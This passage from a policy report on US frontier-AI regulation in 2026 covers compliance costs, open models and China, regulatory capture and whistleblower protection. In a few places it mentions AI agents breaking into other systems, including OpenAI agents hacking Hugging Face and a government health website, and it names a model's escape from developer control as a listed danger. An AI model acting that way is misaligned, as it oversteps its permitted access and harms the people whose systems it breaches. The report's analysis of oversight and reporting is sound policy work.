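| Soto and colleagues | October–December 2025 | 0.75 points of annualised growth | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | January–March 2026 | About 1.18 points | 0.73 points, when the economy grew 2.1% |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Furman | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | Extra spending worth 1.3% of GDP | GDP about 0.3% higher |

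These results disagree less than they seem to. Furman estimates how much larger the economy is than it would have been without the boom, while the others measure growth over a shorter period. A quarter in which AI adds 0.73 points to annualised growth makes the economy only about 0.18% larger. Furman also uses the Federal Reserve's economic model, in which the extra demand raises interest rates and so reduces investment elsewhere. Knightley rounds his figure down to about a third because it includes some ordinary office computers and software.

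EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher estimate by Torsten Slok, an economist at an investment firm, but it is unclear whether he subtracted imports. Estimates for 2025 vary even more. Furman calculated that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year, while Goldman Sachs' chief economist put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026).

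Rising share prices contribute about as much to AI's economic effect as construction does. Furman finds that the stock market boom roughly doubles that effect, to 0.6% of GDP, because wealthier households spend more. Knightley estimates the extra spending at about $144 billion a year. If a new law frightened investors, the economic damage could therefore be much larger than the cost of complying with it.

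So far, AI's contribution to economic growth has come mainly from spending on equipment and from share prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect on productivity still appears small, although they think large and lasting gains are likely. Those gains are a better reason for caution about regulation than the current construction boom.

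### Would a reporting rule reduce investment?

An industry's size doesn't show how it would respond to a rule. Furman's figures suggest that a law that cut the extra data-centre spending by a tenth would make GDP only about 0.03% smaller, or roughly $10 billion a year. If share gains fell by the same proportion, the loss would be about $20 billion. Those are large sums, but companies seem unlikely to cancel a tenth of their extra construction to avoid sending the government their test results.

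Investment figures from 2026 don't suggest that reporting rules would slow investment. After California's SB 53 took effect in January, private fixed investment grew at annual rates of 6.1%, 7.7% and 12% in the next three quarters, according to Richter. The last of these quarters began just after the government had forced Fable 5 offline and held back GPT-5.6, which was far more disruptive than a reporting rule. Companies plan data centres years ahead, so any effect could be delayed, and nobody can observe how much they would have invested without these measures.

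Cruz's comparison with Europe has a similar weakness, because the American economy has also benefited from cheap energy, a growing population and deep capital markets. Even if light regulation of the internet helped, it doesn't follow that requiring a few reports from the largest AI developers would do much harm.

### What would compliance cost?

There are few reliable estimates of what it costs to comply with rules for frontier AI. The table starts with the Biden administration's estimate of 333 hours a year per company, which CCIA thought far too low. It applies that estimate, and some much higher ones, to a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold above which SB 53's full duties apply. The hourly rate, salaries and audit fee are assumptions chosen to favor the industry's argument.

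| Assumption | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours at $200 an hour | $67,000 | 0.01% |
| Ten times as many hours | $667,000 | 0.13% |
| Ten full-time staff at $500,000 each | $5 million | 1% |
| The same staff and a $5 million outside audit | $10 million | 2% |

The last row applies to the Illinois act and FRONTIER, but not to SB 53.

European cost estimates for a different kind of rule are also low. In 2021, researchers advising the European Commission estimated what a quality-management system would cost under the draft AI Act for high-risk uses such as hiring software. They put it at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. At the top of that range, the first year would cost roughly 0.1% of $500 million. Frontier developers, however, have other duties.

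These sums leave out some costs. Lawyers would have to review each report, and a leaked report could reveal trade secrets or lead to a lawsuit. The tests can be expensive, but leading developers already run most of them, so a law would add only the tests they would otherwise skip.

How a law is drafted also makes a large difference. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have imposed safety duties before training began, as well as penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under SB 53, a single maximum fine for the developer in the table would be 0.2% of revenue, less than the cost of the ten-person team.

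### Small firms and open models

Opponents are right that fixed costs fall harder on small companies. The $667,000 in the table would be 6.7% of revenue for a startup earning $10 million. But a startup that small would rarely reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, RAISE and FRONTIER. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than early-stage startups can afford. A company with that much to spend on training can also pay someone to write a report.

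Moran's bill would base reporting requirements mainly on a model's capabilities, so a small company with a very capable model could have to report. Exempting that company would defeat the bill's purpose, because its model might be as dangerous as a large company's. Congress could instead let small companies file shorter reports.

Most current open models would also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about one-seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold in these laws. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, took slightly fewer.

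The objection has more force for larger open models. The think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting duties could disproportionately burden open projects, which don't fit ordinary ideas of who owns or holds a model. A developer can report its own tests before publishing the weights, but it cannot monitor what strangers do with their copies. An incident-reporting law should therefore cover only what the developer knows or can reasonably find out. Access tiering is a bigger problem because it is incompatible with publishing the weights.

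### What would restricted access cost?

Developers spend staff time on reports, but they lose sales when they restrict a release. Suppose the developer with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to increase its sales by 20%, or $100 million a year. A 30-day delay would cost it about $8 million, or 1.6% of its annual revenue, and a 90-day delay would cost about $25 million, or 4.9%. These losses are 12 to 37 times the $667,000 in the table. If the developer could never sell the model to the public, it would lose up to the full $100 million a year.

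The actual losses would often be smaller. Some customers would wait, and others would keep paying for the older model. Trusted partners may also pay for the restricted one. A company that sells two versions, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, gives up only the sales that depend on the blocked capabilities. A law that restricted specific capabilities would cost developers much less than one that kept whole models off the market.

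Restrictions can also drive customers away permanently. A company that lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June might reasonably prefer an open model it can run on its own computers. Few American customers have switched so far. Carollo and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI use open models, though adoption has grown much more among intensive users who shop around for cheap services.

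### Would a review hand the lead to China?

Trump gave China as a reason for calling off the May signing, and that argument can be quantified. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of 29 May 2026, that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines the results of many tests. An October analysis on the same page puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

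The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's general estimate were too low by the same factor, the gap would be nearly eight months.

| Estimated gap | 30-day review as a share of the gap | 90-day review as a share of the gap |
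|---|---|---|
| Four months (general ability) | 25% | 74% |
| Six to seven months (hacking) | 14–16% | 42–49% |
| Eight months (general ability, if public tests understate it by half) | 12% | 37% |

On these figures, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 in Trump's executive order was a significant concession to the industry. If open models trail closed ones by four months, as in the first estimate, a 90-day review would leave them only about a month behind the best closed models on the market. The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 equalled about 16% of that four-month gap.

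The gap between open and closed models is a poor measure of the American lead over China. Epoch's list includes closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and open American ones from OpenAI and Google. China's best unreleased model may be better than anything its companies have published. A country's position also depends on chips, data centres, and how widely its companies and armed forces use AI, none of which Epoch's index measures.

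Months can be a misleading measure even of the gap between models. Epoch puts the average gap at eight points on its index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lead for closed frontier models as a group can therefore represent eight months of one company's work.

The calculation also assumes that delaying a release delays development, but a company can train its next model while officials review the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and each one waits 30 days for review. It finishes models on days 0, 90 and 180, and releases them on days 30, 120 and 210. Each release is 30 days late, but the delays don't add up, so the tenth model is also 30 days late rather than 300.

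A review would slow development if it took up scarce engineers or computing power, or if the company needed the lost revenue for its next training run. It could also delay what the company learns from how customers use the model. These effects are probably modest for a 30-day review, but a 90-day review would be a bigger problem, especially for a company that releases a new version every three months.

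Restricting a release can also help the United States against China. Government agencies and trusted partners could use the model before the public and foreign attackers could. American developers have accused Chinese competitors of training on the outputs of American models, which competitors can't do until those outputs are available. China itself has required many public chatbots since 2023 to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Those rules deal largely with political content, but Chinese companies have remained competitive under them.

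The argument from delay hardly applies to reporting. A developer can send test results on the day it releases a model, and an incident report doesn't hold up a release. Espionage is a better China-based objection, since a government file on how to defeat the safeguards of every leading model would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the records of about 22 million people from its personnel office. A reporting law should therefore require no more detail than officials need and keep it off ordinary email, as the industry asked in 2024.

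### Do early rules freeze bad standards?

The evidence supports this objection more than the others, at least for rules based on computing power. ITIF warned in 2024 that computing thresholds could miss strong models that use less computing, and asked for thresholds based on performance instead. Epoch AI's figures now show this happening. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 1/86 as many operations. Even GPT-5 may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations, although Epoch calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

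The problem will get worse as models become more efficient. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods triple their efficiency each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years. Under FRONTIER, only Congress could lower the threshold to keep up.

This is a good reason to change the threshold, but a weak reason to have no law. Congress could let an agency decide which models are covered, as Moran's bill does. Incident reporting also depends less on settled science, because officials can ask whether an agent broke into someone else's computer without an agreed measure of danger. The answers would help them write better standards later. Restricting access depends much more on good tests, because a false alarm takes a useful model away from its customers.

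### What incidents and distrust cost

Supporters of regulation also argue from growth, saying that accidents and public distrust cost the industry money. OpenAI's search through its old agent runs cost more in a day and a half than the $667,000 the table gives for a year of reporting. A reporting law wouldn't have saved OpenAI that money, and might have required the search sooner. But other companies could have learned from an early report and fixed the same weakness in their own systems.

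Distrust can also lead to much harsher rules. AP reported in December that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. A new group, Irreplaceable, had begun a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, costing at least $1 million. A company that fears a halt has a financial reason to accept incident reporting if it makes the public less afraid.

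The largest risk is a fall in share prices. In December, Wall Street forecasters warned that a sudden drop in AI shares would reduce AI investment and spending by wealthy households (The Business Times, *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, 2026). Furman's simulation suggests that losing the boom and its share gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year, or roughly $170 billion. If a reporting law cost 15 developers $10 million each, or $150 million in total, it would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such a collapse by about one in 1,100.

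Nobody knows whether reporting would reduce that chance. Investors could also panic because a report revealed a problem they would otherwise not have heard about. The investment figures that weaken the industry's warnings also weaken this argument. Business investment accelerated in the same quarter that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so one widely publicised incident did not stop companies from building.

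## Is this regulatory capture?

The public evidence does not show that the AI industry has captured federal policy on frontier models. Regulatory capture means steering public rules towards an industry's interest and away from the public's, either by weakening the rules or by shaping them against competitors. The cancelled signing of 21 May comes closest to this, because industry figures intervened and the order then changed in their favour, but nobody has shown that they caused the change. There is little sign that companies stopped a federal reporting law, and some of the largest developers now ask for one. When the government restricted releases in June, officials put pressure on companies rather than the other way round.

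### Why industries might want rules, or none

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas economists had often explained regulation as a cure for market failures. An industry with enough political power can use the state to get subsidies, fix prices and keep newcomers out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

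Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small industry can prevail politically over a large public. Suppose a reporting law would cost five developers $10 million a year each and be worth $1 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain almost seven times what the developers lost. But each developer would have enough money at stake to justify hiring lobbyists, while few Americans would write to Congress over $1 a year.

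Olson's argument fits the absence of a law better than Stigler's does, since the airlines in Stigler's example wanted strict rules. But Olson's argument works best when the few companies affected all want the same thing, and in 2026 AI developers were funding both sides of the debate.

Bruce Yandle introduced the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they removed legal competition for the day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. The comparison helps identify who profits from a rule, but a rule can be good for the public even if some companies profit from it.

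### What would prove capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also expect the pattern to be consistent or repeated.

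A match between what a company wants and what the government does is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Carpenter makes this point, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. If a company wanted no law and Congress passed none, the company may simply have been lucky.

Other definitions are much looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article that warns of capture by dominant technology firms, quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's description of capture as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, almost any successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying by safety groups. Critics of AI policy also use the word for opposite problems. Investors usually mean rules so strict that they shut out startups, while consumer groups usually mean rules that are too weak.

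### What researchers have found

The most useful study of the question is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). In January and February 2024, its lead author held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and other groups, mostly in the United States. He showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

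| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers, or supply the computing they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
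| Media capture | Influence coverage, for example by sponsoring content | 7 |

Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel, but they were speaking a year and a half before Leading the Future began raising money for the midterms. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that this was happening. One said AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to want such protection. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial share offering in history.

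Wei and colleagues reported that most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews record what informed people believed about influence before the events of 2026. They can suggest where to look for capture, but they can't show that it happened.

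*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common arguments in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The paper calls capture an emergency but says that measuring its extent was not an aim. The count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and one of its largest categories is companies' disputed or unlawful conduct under existing privacy, copyright and competition law. Such conduct can happen without any influence over the rules.

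Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments sent to ten federal agencies on 40 AI matters. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society, the opposite of what we would expect if companies controlled agencies by flooding them with technical material. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators. They did not test whether agencies did what businesses asked, and earlier research they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. The comments also provide no information about private calls.

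The "information management" in the table matters most for a reporting law. Companies can more easily influence officials who depend on them for facts about their models, and Wei and colleagues suggest reporting requirements as a partial remedy. The lack of a reporting duty therefore makes future capture more likely, whatever the reason Congress hasn't passed one.

### Staff who change sides

People also carry influence when they move between industry and government. One of Wei's interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Companies also help pay for technical staff in congressional offices, and a former congressional staffer said that this expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to pursue the most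 extreme regulation. That could mean industry money softens the rules, or that offices with more expertise drop bad ideas.

Several of Trump's advisers came from the industry. Besides Sacks, they have included Sriram Krishnan, who came from Andreessen's firm, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who came from the AI data company Scale AI. Officials have also moved from government into the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI safety institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, one of Biden's national security officials, both joined Anthropic.

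The experts disagreed about how much these moves mattered in 2024, though some expected them to become more common once there were AI rules to interpret. Shared careers may explain why an official and a company think alike. But to show capture, a critic would need to identify a decision that the official would have made differently without those ties, and no such decision on reporting is publicly known.

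### The companies that ask for rules

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Within about a day of doing so, it told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach, which it had documented four weeks earlier.

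OpenAI's changes of position are a good reason to judge companies by how they respond to actual bills. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

Anthropic has been more consistent, though it has asked for more over time. It supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei, its chief executive, explained in June 2026 that the company had begun with transparency because rules written too early might create pointless work and miss the most important risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models* reports that he went further and called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

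Anthropic then wrote a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

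The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model.

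The last part would help Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in such a safeguard after June. If the bill also limited export controls, Commerce would have had to convince a judge to shut down Fable 5 instead of just sending a letter. But other developers would get the same protection, and a court hearing is a normal check on the power to shut down a product.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists his five rules:

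- risk assessments that also cover internal training and use
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties
- outside evaluators with the same access as employees
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help improve future ones
- limits on training or using models whose abilities outrun their safeguards

The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Brockman had earlier been a major donor to Leading the Future.

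| Proposal | Developers covered | What the government could stop | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Those with the most capable models | Any model without a licence | Not part of the proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn 2026 | Those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | A model with a catastrophic near-term risk, through a judge | Overrides some |
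| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Those with the most advanced models | Training or use, under set conditions | Federal minimum; states may go further |

Anthropic based the bill, including its size thresholds, on a framework it published in June. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, points out that by the end of November Amodei was presenting his principles as a floor and opposing broad preemption. He may have changed his mind, or he may have adapted to the midterms, in which voters gave control of Congress to a party less willing to override the states.

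### Would these rules keep rivals out?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The next month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of trying to manipulate legislators into restricting open models, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

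These accusers have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, Meta had built its AI strategy around open models, and Le Pogam sells an AI product. For this reason, Wei and colleagues questioned whether some corporate accusations of capture were sincere.

Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue under $500 million and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the concern about small firms, but it doesn't resolve the concern about well-funded challengers. Anthropic's bill would apply to a challenger once it spent $1 billion a year on research, even if it had no revenue.

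Staff and an outside audit costing $10 million a year would take 1% of such a challenger's research budget. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026), and $10 million is about 0.015% of that. The burden would be proportionally 65 times heavier on the challenger, so the rule would favour Anthropic slightly. But a reporting duty that takes 1% of the research budget won't keep out a company that can raise a billion dollars a year for research.

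Altman's licensing proposal fit Stigler's theory much better, because an agency that grants licences can also refuse them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups outside the industry could also capture a central AI regulator, and names lawyers, media companies and health care among those with something to lose from AI. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it has less force against a reporting law, because an office that only receives reports can't withhold approval.

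Amodei's waiting period is harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a rule that delays everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's position. But the company with the best model also loses the most when it can't use that model for research. The proposal would also be stricter than Anthropic's own practice. The company is starting with a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

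A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may support regulation because they want to write their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. This motive fits part of Amodei's list, since Anthropic already assesses internal risks and works with embedded evaluators, but it doesn't fit the longer wait or the power to stop a company's training.

Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres. Those measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company stands to gain more directly from them than from a reporting rule.

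Others say his proposals are too mild. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company that expects strict rules can gain by proposing moderate ones first. But if Anthropic is the bootlegger in Yandle's story, it has had little success in getting a law passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

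### The missing reporting law

The public interest is fairly easy to define here. Officials should learn quickly when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, provided reporting costs little. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, but preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Reporting also appears inexpensive for the developers concerned.

Policy clearly moved away from that interest in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and ended the reporting duty. The evidence that the industry caused this is weak. Trump had promised at a rally in December 2023 to cancel the order, which he linked to the censorship of Americans. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed him partly because of his technology policies, but not until July 2024. The trade group CCIA had asked for fewer reports and more time to write them, not for an end to reporting. If Trump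 would have revoked the order without any company's encouragement, the industry benefited from his dislike of regulation but did not capture him.

He may have absorbed that view from people in the industry. Researchers call it cultural capture when officials come to share an industry's assumptions without making a deal. But this is hard to test, because a captured official and a sincere one would say and do the same things. Also, Republicans opposed regulation long before AI companies became rich.

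In Congress, the failure of the reporting bills so far looks more like an ordinary political defeat than capture. Groups often lose in Congress because leaders have other priorities or two sides can't agree. Supporters of reporting had sponsors in both parties, wealthy donors and lobbyists of their own. Companies that insisted on preemption made a deal harder, but they did so openly. Proving capture would require evidence that legislators gave up what they thought was right because the industry wanted them to. Private pressure leaves few traces, so the charge could still be true.

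### The cancelled signing

The events of 21 May meet more of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Musk and Zuckerberg, two of the three men who reportedly spoke to Trump before he called off the signing, run companies that the order would have affected. The industry therefore acted and had a plausible motive, and policy then moved in the direction that some companies wanted.

The public interest is harder to define in this case, because a longer voluntary review might have found more dangers but attracted fewer companies. There is also no evidence linking the calls to the shorter review. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly favoured the order, so even if the callers got their way, one part of the industry prevailed over another.

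It was also a single episode that delayed the order by 12 days. By the same standard, Nvidia's long campaign to sell chips to China is a better candidate for capture, although people still dispute whether the sales harm the national interest.

### The informal control of releases

Industry capture is a poor explanation for the restrictions of June 2026, because leading companies disliked them. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, wanted a formal process instead of "a one-off license process", according to PYMNTS. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. An adviser who works with major developers said it felt as if they were "walking on eggshells".

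The report that led to the shutdown came from researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, so a competitor could in theory have used the government against Anthropic. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, and there is no public evidence that it asked for Fable 5 to be taken off the market.

In 1987, the legal scholar Fred McChesney described the opposite of capture, which he called rent extraction, in which politicians threaten an industry with costly rules to obtain money or support from it. The companies' fear in June fits that theory, and so does the fact that six of them signed Trump's Accord in September. But there is no evidence that officials wanted anything for themselves. Anthropic's promises to Commerce concerned security and reporting, which a government can reasonably ask for.

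The informal system could still be captured later. Its framework is secret, so a company with friends in the White House could get a faster review without its competitors finding out. The Accord also lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Wei and colleagues raised the same worry about AI auditors in 2024. Congress could reduce the risk by having a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers.

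## What has employee dissent changed?

Dissent by AI company employees has changed OpenAI's contracts and helped put whistleblower protection on Congress's agenda, but it has not led to a federal reporting law. In 2024, OpenAI dropped a term under which departing employees could lose their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. The sponsor of the main federal whistleblower bill cites such agreements as a reason for introducing it. The 2026 protests were much larger, but they came just after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

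### What only employees can report

Without a reporting duty, the government learns what a model did inside a company only if the company tells it, a victim notices or an employee speaks up. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach. During that time, only someone at OpenAI could have told the agency about it.

Employees can also tell officials things that a standard form would miss, such as whether managers cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. But they choose whether to speak, and the most worried employee may not have seen the relevant records. So whistleblower protection, a legal bar on punishing employees who disclose dangers or violations, can't replace a duty to report. It could help enforce one, because an insider may be the only person who can tell officials that a company left an incident out of its report.

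### What keeps them quiet

Confidentiality agreements bar employees from revealing what they learn at work. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism, even when it is based on public information. Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, since an employee who publishes the details of a jailbreak also helps attackers, but a lifelong ban on criticism is much harder to justify.

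Shares give employees another reason to keep quiet. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after a set time at the company. Anyone who resigns or loses their job before then forfeits the unvested shares. Foreign employees may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

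Retaliation is also difficult to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with similar concerns may decide not to risk raising them.

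### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. An employee who believes a model could soon help someone build a weapon may have no violation to report, because no federal law forbids developing such a model.

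California's SB 53 partly fills this gap for employees who assess or manage a developer's most serious safety risks. The table compares it with the federal law for government employees and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in 2025.

| Law or bill | Who is protected | What danger counts, besides violations |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Most federal civil servants | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
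| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who handle serious safety risks | A catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

The Medicare breach shows how much the wording of whistleblower protections matters. If a member of OpenAI's security staff had wanted to tell officials about it in August, SB 53 would probably not have protected them, because the breach was far less serious than a catastrophe. Ordinary whistleblower law might have covered a report of a crime, but it would have been hard to show the intent that the main hacking statute requires.

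Under Grassley's bill, the employee would have had a better case. A break-in at a government health website might reasonably count as a substantial and specific danger, even if the agent reached no patient records. But the bill protects warnings to American officials and to the employee's own managers, so an employee who wrote directly to the Australian agency might have had no protection.

### Demands and results

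| Protest | Main demand | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company without losing vested shares | OpenAI dropped the term | Strong: OpenAI backed down under press coverage |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Safe ways to disclose dangers | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Partial: the sponsor cites the same kind of agreement |
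| Staff letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | Governor Newsom's signature | A veto, then a whistleblower clause in SB 53 | Weak: SB 1047 already had such a clause |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow automated AI research | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong for the endorsements only |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Coordination between companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | New bills and a failed attempt to pass one in the Senate | Mostly timing |

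### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign the company's lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The news site Vox revealed the terms that May, and within a week OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and was releasing most of them from the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel shares.

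Here, the link between protest and result is clear. OpenAI could fix the problem by itself, the term was embarrassing to defend, and the company gave up little by dropping it. But the change didn't permit employees to disclose confidential information about a model's dangers.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

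- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed

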